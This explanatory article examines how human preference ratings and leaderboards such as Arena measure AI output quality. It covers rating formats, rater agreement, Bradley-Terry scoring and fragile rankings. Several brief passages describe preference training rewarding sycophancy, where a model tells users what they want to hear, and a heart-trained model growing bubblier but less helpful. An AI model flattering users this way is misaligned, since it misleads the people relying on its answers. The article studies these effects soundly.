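# Human preference ratings as a measure of AI output quality

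## What a preference rating is and what it stands in for

A preference rating is a person's report of which of two or more AI outputs they prefer, or of how much they like one. Companies and researchers collect these reports because much of what people ask a language model for, such as a condolence letter or a plan for a week in Lisbon, has no single correct answer to check against. Someone has to judge the result, and asking which version they prefer is about the simplest way to get that judgment.

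The best-known collection of preference ratings belongs to Arena, a public website where visitors type in a request, get answers from two anonymous models and vote. Arena uses the votes to rank the models. In the week of 16–22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1,527 points, seven ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly round-up of the rankings. The article cautions that the ranking reflects what users like and is not an absolute test of ability. Anyone who runs such an evaluation, or has to decide whether to believe one, needs to know how closely users' preferences correspond to quality.

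In an invented example, a baker whose oven only shows Fahrenheit asks two models whether 400 is the right setting for a bread recipe that calls for 220 °C. One model replies that 220 °C is 428 °F and suggests setting the dial to 425. The other congratulates the baker on a first loaf, says 400 is just right, and adds neatly laid-out tips about steam, scoring the dough and letting the bread cool. The baker votes for the second reply, which is pleasant to read but gives a temperature 28 °F too low.

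The vote records that this person, on that day, picked the warm answer over the other one, but not why. Several different reasons would produce the same record. The baker may have enjoyed the reply, or liked hearing that 400 was fine. They may have already done the conversion on their phone, so that the part about steam was the only thing in either answer they could use. Or they may have believed 400 was correct and voted for accuracy as best they could.

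### The forms a rating takes

Arena uses pairwise comparison, in which visitors see two outputs for the same prompt and pick one or call it a tie. In *How It Works*, Arena asks them to decide which answer "best fits your needs", and they learn the models' names only after voting. A model's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Some evaluators also ask how strong the preference is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about someone, participants used a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle.

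For an absolute score, the rater gives a single output a number, often from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, without comparing it to another output.

Ratings also come from buttons inside the product, such as a thumbs up, a thumbs down or a heart. These ratings come from real users with real needs, but they are very rare. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot got a heart. In its data, the team counted every message without a heart as a zero, so the data doesn't distinguish a user who got what they needed and closed the app from one who hated the answer.

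In a live test, or A/B test, a company gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a model and watches how each group behaves. Users don't compare the versions, so the company infers their preference from the differences between the groups. Meta's test had three versions, each answering at least a million prompts.

### Why pairwise comparison became standard

It seems easier to say which of two texts is clearer than to say whether one text deserves a 3 or a 4. People also use scales differently: some never touch the ends, some are generous with everyone. In 2010 Belz and Kow, in *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation*, put this to the test by running three evaluations of computer-generated text in two formats, once with a rating scale and once with a slider that raters pushed towards the better of two texts. The raters judged stated criteria,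 clarity and fluency, and did not just say what they liked. These are the results for clarity, with the scale first and the comparison second:

| Material | Trials | Significant differences between systems | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| References to people in Wikipedia introductions | 300 / 300 | 19 / 26 of 45 | 0.543 / 0.717 |
| Weather forecasts | 484 / 1,210 | 24 / 34 of 55 | 0.497 / 0.626 |
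| Descriptions of pictures | 896 / 3,136 | 7 / 19 of 28 | 0.471 / 0.573 |

A significant difference is a gap between two systems too large to attribute to chance. Kendall's W measures agreement among raters on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that all raters ranked the systems in the same order.

Comparison does better in every row, but the tests on forecasts and picture descriptions were not quite even. Comparing every system with every other took 2.5 to 3.5 times as many trials, and more trials will produce more significant differences in any format. In the forecast experiment, the raters also differed: university staff used the scale, while mostly linguistics students used the comparison slider. Only the Wikipedia experiment had equal numbers of trials, and its results were mixed. For fluency, the scale did slightly better, with 27 significant differences to 24. Belz and Kow suspect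 this is partly because raters in that experiment compared each system only with the human original. The evidence that comparison improves agreement on clarity is therefore good, but the evidence for its other advantages is weaker than the counts suggest.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists judged 150 Chinese paintings both by comparing them and by scoring them. Agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores, and it was still higher for comparisons when the team equalised the number of judgements. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers judged legal documents that a model had written at three deliberately different levels of quality. Pooled for each task, the lawyers' pairwise choices gave an order that correlated 0.908 with the intended one. The correlation was 0.150 when they scored documents against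 a detailed checklist, and a typical judgement took 4.7 minutes, compared with 1.9 for a pairwise choice.

But the better documents were also longer. Yang and colleagues asked lawyers to judge pairs with the lengths reversed, and estimate that about 66% of the above-chance preference for the better document was associated with length. They can't say how much of this is bias, since careful legal work tends to be long.

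A vote between two answers doesn't show whether the winner is good or only the better of two bad ones, which is why Zhao and colleagues keep the scores to anchor the scale. A checklist records why a document scored well.

The formats can also give conflicting results for the same answers. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both scores and pairwise choices and found that they conflicted in 58% of 500 human comparisons. That figure overstates the disagreement, because it counts a tie in one format and a winner in the other as a conflict, as when two answers both score 6 and a rater then picks one. But the conflicts had a pattern, with raters giving denser answers higher scores yet favouring accuracy when they saw two answers side by side. The bread case suggests one way this could happen, since a rater who sees only the warm answer has no other answer to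 suggest that 400 is wrong.

### When averages and win counts mislead

Researchers were slow to switch from scoring outputs to comparing them. When *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) was published, they still usually judged generated text by collecting scores from 1 to 5 and averaging them. The paper uses utility theory, the economists' account of how people choose between uncertain outcomes, to show that the average can rank the worse system first.

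Rounding can give the worse of two systems the higher average score. Suppose a rater privately values stories on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 and rounds each value up to a whole number. System X's stories are all worth 2.9, so they get 3s. Half of system Y's stories are worth 2.1 and get 3s, and the other half are worth 3.1 and get 4s. Y's average score is 3.5 and X's is 3, although Y's stories are worth only 2.6 on average. This can only happen when two systems are close, as they usually are when somebody tests a new version against an old one.

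Averaging ratings across people is also a problem when they use the scale differently. If one rater's scores all fall between 0 and 10 on a hundred-point scale and another's fall between 90 and 100, their scores aren't comparable. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that raters must agree on the best and worst possible outputs and on the score each should get. An evaluator can supply a correct translation and a garbled one as reference points, but nobody can supply the best possible output for a story or any other open-ended task.

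Pairwise comparisons can also mislead, because a narrow loss and a catastrophic failure each count as one loss. A system can win most of its comparisons and still fail catastrophically often enough that people would refuse to use it.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose having each reader form an overall judgment of a system after reading several of its outputs. Each of 90 crowdworkers read five stories from each of several systems, then gave the percentage chance that one system was a better writer than another. The systems were four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 and a set of human authors. This method recovered all five of the preferences they expected, while averaged scores recovered two.

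The expected result depended on the assumption that readers should be indifferent between the human stories and the largest model's, since readers in earlier research couldn't tell such texts apart. But readers can prefer one text to another without being able to tell who wrote either, so the averaged scores that put the largest model above the humans may have reflected a real preference. The experiment also didn't include pairwise comparisons, so the objection to win counts is supported only by argument. The argument is good, and anyone reporting a win rate should probably read through the worst losses too.

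### What people do with the ratings

Developers and evaluators use preference ratings to rank models, decide which version to release and train new ones. LMArena (now Arena) told visitors that their preferences had already changed how labs train models, which ones they release and what they improve next. The site has an incentive to say this because it depends on votes, but labs do use ratings in these ways.

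Developers can't ask people about every answer a model produces during training, so they first build a second model, the reward model, which predicts people's choices by giving each answer a number. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns pairwise results into strength scores. If answer A gets the number *a* and answer B gets *b*, the predicted chance that people choose A is 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)). Equal numbers mean 50%, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Developers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit the choices that people made, then adjust the language model until it writes answers that get high numbers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023) recounts that OpenAI used human ratings both to train InstructGPT in this way and to rank the finished variants.

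A reward model can also help decide which model versions to release. Han and colleagues at Meta built one to predict hearts and used it to score ten model versions' responses to the same 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts they later produced among live users. The team proposes holding back any version that scores badly, provided that separate checks cover helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

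### Odds and odds ratios

Studies of ratings often report their results as odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If an answer wins 50 of 100 comparisons as written and 60 of 100 with an opening compliment, its odds of winning rise from 50/50, or 1, to 60/40, or 1.5. The odds ratio is 1.5 divided by 1, or 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that the compliment made no difference, and a ratio below 1 would mean that it made the answer less likely to win. An odds ratio of 1.5 is easy to misread as a 50% increase in the win rate, which in this example rose by only 20%, from 50 wins to 60.

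Han and colleagues used odds ratios to choose which button to learn from. For every ten percentage points more hearts a new user gave on the first day, the odds that they were still using the chatbot in the second week were 1.08 times as high. The odds ratio was 1.05 for thumbs up and 0.93 for thumbs down. If the baseline retention rate is 50%, an odds ratio of 1.08 corresponds to about 52%. This is a correlation, and people who give hearts may also be more likely to keep using the chatbot for other reasons, though the team adjusted for how much people used it on the first day.

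### What a vote may express

The four bakers stand for four things that a vote can express: enjoyment, agreement, usefulness to this person, and quality by a stated standard.

Hearts probably come closest to measuring enjoyment. They are most common in companionable chat, recommendations and personal writing, and users often leave one as a friendly way to end the conversation. When Meta trained a version of its model heavily towards hearts, it got 28% more of them in the live test and its tone became noticeably bubblier, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. That score came from another reward model, built on annotators' pairwise choices. Either version could therefore fairly be described as the one people preferred, depending on which rating was used.

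A rater may prefer a response because it agrees with them, like the baker who wanted to hear that 400 was fine. Rewarding agreement encourages sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. A rating can also reflect how useful the response is to that particular person, which is what Arena asks raters to judge. People can differ on this without anybody being wrong. For example, a professional baker has no use for tips about steam.

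Ratings can measure quality by a stated standard only if someone states the standard, and often nobody does. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) observes that many rating schemes leave the criteria vague, especially with expert raters, because the organisers don't think it is their place to tell experts what matters. Even a stated criterion can be ambiguous if it is only one word. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Checking whether raters are consistent won't catch this, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give the same verdict next month even if the evaluator meant something else.

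Some votes express very little. In a search for inconsistencies, Ghafouri and colleagues found an extreme case in which a rater gave the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions. In a more ordinary case, ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their comparisons after three days and picked the same side 68% of the time. The figure was 74% where they had first said "much better" and 59% where they had said "slightly better". This covers only 75 comparisons, but it suggests that asking raters how strong their preference is is worth the small extra effort.

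The four tend to coincide when the rater can clearly see the difference between two outputs. Hu and colleagues analysed OpenAI's published data on human choices between summaries and found that the least favoured traits were excessive brevity, straying from the main point and made-up facts. Readers dislike such summaries, can't use them, and would mark them down by any sensible standard. It presumably helps that a reader can check a summary against the original.

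Preference ratings diverge from output quality when answers are hard to check or when the right answer is unwelcome. Meta's users seldom gave hearts to refusals, including appropriate ones, so the reward model learned to give appropriate refusals lower scores.

Any of the four can be worth measuring. A company that makes a companion app, for example, may want to measure enjoyment. But whether a rating is valid depends on what the evaluator wants to learn, so the evaluator has to decide that before anyone votes. The baker's vote for the warm answer is good evidence if the aim is to learn which reply people prefer. To learn which model gets oven temperatures right, the evaluator could give raters the conversion and ask them which answer is correct, or do the calculation without raters.

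## Choosing the question and the raters

Evaluators have to turn what they want to learn into a question and find people who can answer it. Arena asks visitors which answer best fits their needs. If an evaluator instead asked which answer is more accurate, or clearer, the same raters might pick a different winner from the same two answers.

### "Which do you prefer?"

An open question about preference needs no definitions, and raters can answer it quickly. It also lets them report problems that the evaluator didn't think of. If a model signs every email with the wrong name, raters asked only about clarity can't report it. But with an open question, the evaluator can't tell what raters gave weight to, and they may have given very little to accuracy.

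Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tried to measure those weights. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Most came from four models of the time, and the rest were reference texts supplied with the tasks. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important. A different group looked for ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, going off topic, getting a fact wrong or misreporting something in the request. The researchers then estimated how far the overall score fell when each kind of error was present.

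Six of the ten kinds lowered the score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and misreporting had much smaller effects. The other four kinds were so rare in these texts that the experiment can't show whether people mind them.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, found something similar in early votes from Arena. They had OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo label about 5,200 pairs of answers for 29 properties, then estimated how much each property affected the vote with the others held equal. An answer with fewer severe errors than its rival had a 63% chance of winning, compared with 52% for moderate errors and 49% for minor ones. When voters expressed an opinion in their request, supporting that opinion helped an answer more than any other property. Voters also disliked answers that admitted the model's limits.

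Li and colleagues describe people as less sensitive to errors than GPT-4-Turbo, which favoured the answer with fewer severe errors 76% of the time. But GPT-4-Turbo had also labelled the errors, so it's not surprising that it preferred answers in which it had found fewer. The 63% is also an average over very different requests. Voters cared most about rich information, length and neat formatting when the request was for advice, but on questions of knowledge, freedom from severe errors influenced them more than anything else.

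Asking raters to explain their choices is a fairly cheap way to learn more about their judgments. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of preference ratings, raters wrote a sentence or two about each choice. Words about correctness, such as "accurate", appeared in 62.4% of explanations for science and mathematics requests and 55.1% of those for code. People don't always know why they chose something, and a rater who writes "more accurate" may have misjudged the accuracy. Still, the explanations show that many raters were at least trying to judge it.

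### "Which is more accurate?"

If accuracy matters, the obvious remedy is to ask about it. This only works if raters can tell. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write in a cautious or an authoritative tone. Crowdworkers looked for factual errors, with instructions to check claims on Wikipedia or Google, and the researchers checked a sample of the texts themselves. Leaving out refusals, these are the shares of texts in which each group found a factual error:

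| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone became more confident, the researchers found more errors and the crowdworkers found fewer. The researchers weren't neutral judges of their own hypothesis, as they acknowledge, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 2.2% and 24.6%. The cautious texts may have contained fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims.

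If crowdworkers also overlooked most factual errors in the first experiment, the effect on overall scores was probably small more because they didn't notice the errors than because they didn't mind them. The models are now old, and current ones make different errors, but a rater who doesn't know the answer will still have trouble spotting them. An evaluator who wants raters to judge accuracy should give them the correct answer or a reliable source, or find raters who already know the subject.

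Raters also struggle to judge one criterion separately from their general impression. As a check, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written for a different request. These answers were irrelevant but no less factual, and raters had instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters still marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory.

Some criteria are hard to understand. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues asked 20 people to judge answers from a simulated workplace assistant on ten criteria. Nine participants had trouble deciding whether a text was honest. Some thought honesty was a matter of emotion, or said they would need to know the author's intentions, which is a problem when the author is a language model. Participants also had trouble telling readability from fluency,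 even though they had definitions of both.

Each extra criterion also takes time. Five of the participants compared 28 pairs of texts on all ten criteria, which makes 280 judgments. They took 61 minutes on average, and some admitted to skimming. The five who scored each text on each criterion took 26 minutes.

*Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) used a much worse setup. It recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers saw a "preference vector" of (0.7071, 0.7071) for helpfulness and verbosity, which means equal weight on both, and were asked which answer was more aligned with it. They were paid one cent per comparison, or 60 cents an hour if they spent a minute on each. They may not have understood the question, and taking the majority vote of three workers per item does little to fix that.

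A plainly worded question can also influence people's choices. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which people compare two paths through a task and only the question changes. One version is "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and another is "Which path reflects better decision-making?" A sensible decision can turn out badly, so the two questions can have different answers even when both are clear.

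The order of questions matters too. Hosking and colleagues asked the error-checkers for an overall score at the end, and those scores followed the errors more closely than scores from people who had never seen the list. An evaluator who wants an unprompted preference should ask for it first, or ask people who haven't checked for errors. In the bread example, raters would say which reply they preferred before they saw the correct conversion. For an informed overall judgment, it makes sense to put the error check first.

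### What raters have heard about the model

Even when the question is well worded, ratings can reflect opinions that people formed before they saw any output. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 162 paid participants in the United States one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Participants first saw a page that gave a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of them read about the model they were about to use, another third about a better model, and the rest about a weaker one. They then worked with their assigned model to recreate an image, write a message about a sales job and invent funny acronyms.

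People who expected the better model initially rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 among those who expected a weaker one. After three tasks, the gap had narrowed but not closed. The quality of people's work depended on the model they actually used, and the researchers found no effect of what people had read about it.

Morabito and colleagues also looked at what predicted changes in people's opinions, using one scale for usefulness and ease of use and another for intelligence. Opinions rose when the model met or beat expectations, with standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 on the two scales. People who scored one standard deviation higher on expectations met scored about half a standard deviation higher on change of opinion. Growing confidence in working with the model also predicted a rise, with coefficients of 0.47 and 0.36. The coefficients for the quality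 of the finished work, −0.01 and 0.11, were not distinguishable from zero.

The researchers conclude that user ratings, including the votes behind public leaderboards, measure expectations at least as much as the model. This goes further than their evidence supports. GPT-5 scored the finished work, and its scores correlated at only 0.30 with human raters' scores. The human raters agreed with one another no better, but a measure this noisy will tend to look like a poor predictor of anything. The researchers also analyzed how far opinions moved, not where they ended up. Most importantly, the participants thought they knew which model they were using, whereas Arena hides the models' names until people have voted.

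The study is a good argument for hiding the models' names from raters, though Morabito and colleagues point out that this only works if raters can't recognise a model from its style. The study is also a reason to be careful with ratings from inside a product or from a trial among a company's staff, where everybody knows what they are using. In those cases, the evaluator can ask people beforehand how good they expect the model to be and take the answers into account.

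### Volunteers, paid raters and experts

The best rater would know the subject, have time to read both answers and care which is better. Such raters are hard to find, so evaluators usually have to decide which of these qualities they can do without.

Volunteers rate answers without pay and bring their own questions. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes an arena that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. By February 2026 visitors had entered more than 600,000 prompts, mostly in French, and cast more than 250,000 votes. They don't need an account, so the site has almost no information about them. Schools and universities use it a lot, so a vote on a chemistry answer could come from a chemist or from a pupil trying out the site in class.

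Some volunteers have no stake in the answer because they come to test the models rather than to get something done, and they tend to write shorter, simpler prompts. Volunteers are also often reluctant to enter confidential work because the site may publish what they type. Termignon and colleagues warn that the resulting ranking may not reflect how well models perform in professional use.

Termignon and colleagues also list ways votes could be skewed, though they haven't measured these effects on their own site. People may think a fast answer is more fluent or reliable. compar:IA shows both answers together once both are ready, which should remove much of this advantage, but they think differences in generation time may still affect attention. People may also give too much weight to an answer's opening lines, as other researchers have found.

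Part of the reason may be that people don't read to the end. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues blurred the text on the screen, so that 300 paid raters had to uncover it with the mouse as they read. Raters rarely skipped words at the start of an answer but skipped more towards the end, especially in the answer they later rejected. This doesn't show that the unread part would have changed their minds, and raters who disagreed with each other had read about as much as those who agreed. But raters are less likely to vote against an answer because of a mistake in its last paragraph. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking a comprehension question about the later part of each answer.

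Such checks are easier with paid raters, because the evaluator can test them, turn away careless ones and pay for the time that checking takes. The evaluator can also recruit a balanced panel, as Prolific, which finds participants for online studies, did for its HUMAINE study. Hosking and colleagues paid 30 pence for an overall rating of two texts and 60 pence for a search for errors, and median earnings were over £13 an hour. But paid raters usually judge answers to somebody else's question, so they have no personal stake in the answer, and payment per item rewards them for finishing quickly.

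Experts can spot errors that other people miss, but they are expensive and scarce. Their preferences may also differ from those of the product's intended users, as happens with fiction.

Surge AI, a company that sells expert ratings, argues that volunteers are the wrong people to ask. It re-checked 500 votes from Arena and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the voter had chosen an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. The company doesn't explain how it picked the votes or who re-checked them, and it has a commercial interest in the result. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, an investor research report, notes that public benchmarks help companies like Surge AI sell their data and evaluation services.

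If there were no ties, two people choosing at random would disagree half the time, so Surge AI's disagreement rate of 52% would be remarkable. But raters with identical instructions also disagree often, on 41% of pairs in the mouse-tracking study by de Langis and colleagues. That study used different material, so the comparison is rough, but 41% is a more sensible baseline for Surge AI's figure than zero.

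LMArena defends open voting on the grounds that preferences are "subjective, diverse, and complex" and that everyone should be able to contribute. Visitors also know what they wanted an answer for, while an expert who re-checks the vote has to guess. Some evidence suggests that outsiders guess badly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people compared answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. A language model given the question, both answers and notes about the person predicted their clear preferences only 59.6% of the time, though a human expert might do better.

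This defence is much weaker for the cake pan question. People who ask whether two pans are the same size presumably don't know, and they vote before they have baked anything. They are the best judges of whether the answer was clear and at the right level for them, but not of whether it was true. An evaluator with a limited budget could have the people who asked the questions rate how well the answers suited them, and use experts only to check the facts.

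### Measuring agreement with kappa

Evaluators usually have several people rate at least some of the same pairs to see how much they agree. The raw percentage overstates their agreement because people sometimes agree by chance, which the kappa statistic corrects for.

Suppose Ana and Ben each compare 100 pairs of answers from an old model and a new one, with no ties allowed:

| | Ben picks new | Ben picks old |
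|---|---|---|
| **Ana picks new** | 45 | 15 |
| **Ana picks old** | 15 | 25 |

They agree on 45 + 25 = 70 pairs, or 0.70. Each of them picks the new model 60 times. If they chose independently at that rate, they would both pick the new model in 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of pairs and both pick the old one in 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Chance agreement is therefore 0.52, and kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

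(0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.18 / 0.48 ≈ 0.38

The same 70% agreement can give a very different kappa. If Ana and Ben each picked the new model 80 times, chance agreement would be 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and kappa would fall to 0.02 / 0.32, or about 0.06. Kappa also depends on how the evaluator records the votes. If the evaluator had shuffled the sides and recorded "left" or "right" instead of "new" or "old", both raters would have picked left about half the time, chance agreement would be 0.50, and the same votes would give a kappa of 0.40. It is best to publish the table of counts along with the kappa.

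When a question has something close to a right answer, kappa can be nearly 1. For *PairPref* (2026), a test of when an assistant should apply what it knows about a user's preferences, two people judged whether a preference was relevant in each of 400 situations. They agreed on 99.25% of them, for a kappa of 0.985. On a related question they agreed all 400 times, and the paper gives no kappa. Kappa is undefined if both raters give the same one answer for every item, because chance agreement is then also 100% and the formula divides zero by zero.

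Agreement on preference ratings is usually much lower. De Langis and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25. This statistic is similar to kappa but works for any number of raters.

High agreement doesn't prove that the raters are right, since they may all overlook the same mistake. In their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues found good agreement about factual errors, 0.64 on another chance-corrected measure. Their second experiment suggests that much of this came from raters agreeing that there were no errors.

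### Finding out why raters disagree

Agreement may be low because the outputs in a pair are so close that each rater could choose either, because some raters aren't paying attention, or because people want different things. The evaluator needs to know which, since collecting more votes averages out random variation but only hides differences in taste. Where tastes differ, it is better to report the groups separately.

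To find out whether raters disagree because their tastes differ or because their choices are inconsistent, researchers can give them some of the same comparisons again a few days later, without showing them their earlier choices. Two people with identical tastes should agree with each other about as often as each agrees with their own earlier choices. If Ana and Ben each repeat 90% of their choices but agree with each other on only 70%, they probably want different things or understand the question differently. If each repeats only 70%, inconsistency alone could explain their disagreement.

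To tell wavering from inattention, the evaluator can look at which choices changed between showings. Attentive raters should mostly change their choices on close pairs, while inattentive raters will be erratic on clear pairs too. Planting pairs in which one answer is obviously worse also helps. When Hosking and colleagues planted answers to the wrong request, crowdworkers scored them below the other answer more than 97% of the time, so most of the workers were evidently reading. The evaluator should also swap the sides on the second showing, because otherwise someone who always clicks on the left will look perfectly consistent.

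In the mouse-tracking study, raters who went back and forth between the two answers were more likely to disagree with other raters, as were those who read more slowly. This behaviour looks more like hesitation over a hard choice than carelessness.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which one person had scored the same exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They judged that 25 of these exchanges gave the rater little to have a preference about, as with replies to "Hello". In another 14, the rater could reasonably have seen the answer in two ways. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, which might seem balanced on one day and evasive on another. Four looked like slips, such as scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt. The researchers had to read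 the cases to sort them, because they couldn't tell the cause from the scores alone.

Dropping the inconsistent raters can change the result. In a separate dataset, where people rated how harmful various prompts were, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Those raters had given harm scores about 13 points lower on average, out of 100. It isn't clear that the verdicts without them are better. Somebody who scores almost everything close to 100 will look very consistent because their scores have so little room to vary. An evaluator who removes raters should publish the result both with and without them.

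## Turning votes into scores and correcting for length, layout and tone

The simplest score is a win rate, which is fair enough when every model has faced the same opponents. On a site like Arena, models face different opponents, so a model matched mostly with weak ones would have a higher win rate than an equally good model that faced strong ones. The Bradley-Terry model, the formula behind reward models, corrects for this by accounting for each opponent's strength.

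### From wins to points

The formula 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)) gives the chance that A beats B, where *a* and *b* are their strengths. The gap *a* − *b* equals the natural logarithm of A's odds of winning, or log-odds. If A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, its odds are 60/40, or 1.5. The natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, so A's score should be 0.405 above B's.

Leaderboards usually convert log-odds to the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A gap of 400 points on it means that the stronger side has odds of ten to one. One unit of log-odds is therefore 400/ln 10, or about 174 points, and A's lead of 0.405 becomes about 70 points. Other gaps convert like this:

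| Lead in points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 7 | 51% |
| 70 | 60% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by seven points in November 2026, which means that voters should prefer Carbon in about 51 out of 100 comparisons.

With more than two models, the software finds the scores that make the votes people cast most likely. This lets it compare models that no voter has seen side by side. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds of each win are 1.5 to 1. Multiplying them gives 2.25 to 1, so A should beat C 69% of the time.

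That prediction can be wrong. One score per model can't represent a case where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which could easily happen if the three are good at different things. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) points out that Arena's original paper assumed a single score without testing that assumption. The 2026 paper tests it on Arena's votes and links the failures to how similar two models' answers are, though the votes aren't enough to determine whether the similarity itself or differences among voters cause them.

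Evaluators also have to decide how to count ties. Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side. If model A wins 60 votes, loses 20 and ties 20, this method gives it a 70% win rate and a 147-point lead, while dropping the ties gives it 75% and 191 points. Both methods are defensible, but an evaluator should say which one produced the published figure. Where voters can answer "both are bad", it's also worth reporting how often they did, because the formula counts a tie between two terrible answers the same as a tie between two excellent ones.

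### How certain a score is

A's 60 wins could partly be luck. A common way to estimate how much is the bootstrap, which draws 100 votes at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. After a thousand rounds of this, the middle 95% of the scores form a 95% confidence interval. For 60 wins in 100 votes, the usual formula gives an interval of about 1 to 140 points, so A is probably ahead, but its lead could be tiny or large. With 6,000 wins in 10,000 votes, the interval would shrink to about 63 to 77 points.

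Confirming a small lead takes many votes. An evaluator relying only on direct comparisons would need about 9,500 of them to show that a seven-point lead isn't luck. A company that compares two versions of its model on 300 prompts can detect a large improvement, but not one of seven points.

Leaderboards often use the intervals to assign ranks. Showdown, a ranking run by the data company Scale AI, places a model below only those rivals whose whole interval lies above its own. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) put GPT-5 Chat first with 1,113 points, Claude Opus 4.1 second with 1,094, and four models in joint third place. The first two intervals didn't overlap, so the order was fairly secure, but with a 19-point lead GPT-5 Chat would be expected to win only about 53 of every 100 comparisons with Claude Opus 4.1.

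These intervals account only for chance, not for a badly worded question or a developer that privately tests several versions and publishes the best one. They also usually treat every vote as if it came from a different person. In *What Wins a Vote?*, an analysis of the French government's arena, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) acknowledge that their intervals can't account for people who voted repeatedly. The problem is worse in a small evaluation. If 20 raters cast 50 votes each, the 1,000 votes reflect only 20 people's tastes, so the evaluator should bootstrap by drawing raters at random, with all their votes, instead of drawing single votes.

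### How few votes can change the winner

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how many votes they would have to remove from a leaderboard to change which model came first. They estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores in full. The table gives the smallest numbers they found. Some rankings use LLM judges, language models that compare answers in place of people.

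| Votes | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, people | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, LLM judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena, people | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena, people | 18 of 10,501 | 0.171% |
| Search Arena, people | 61 of 24,469 | 0.253% |
| MT-bench, LLM judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench, experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Removing under 0.3% of the votes was enough to change the order of models in five of the seven rankings. On Chatbot Arena, two versions of GPT-4 changed places when the researchers removed two votes in which one version had lost to far weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. In the Bradley-Terry model, a loss to a rival that an AI model should beat 95% of the time lowers its score almost twice as much as a loss to an equal.

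This finding is less serious than it sounds because the researchers chose the votes whose removal would change the ranking most. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the winner. If a mayor wins by two votes, removing two of the winner's ballots will also change the result, which shows that the election was close, not that the count was bad. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games similarly changed the top team in the NBA, so the finding isn't peculiar to AI.

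But people do treat first place as meaningful, and here it depended on two votes that an LLM judge rated as atypical. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggested in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that such voters may have clicked the wrong button or not been paying attention. Confidence intervals don't fully solve this, since Huang and colleagues also found rankings in which a model's interval put it alone in first place, but it lost that position when a small set of votes was removed.

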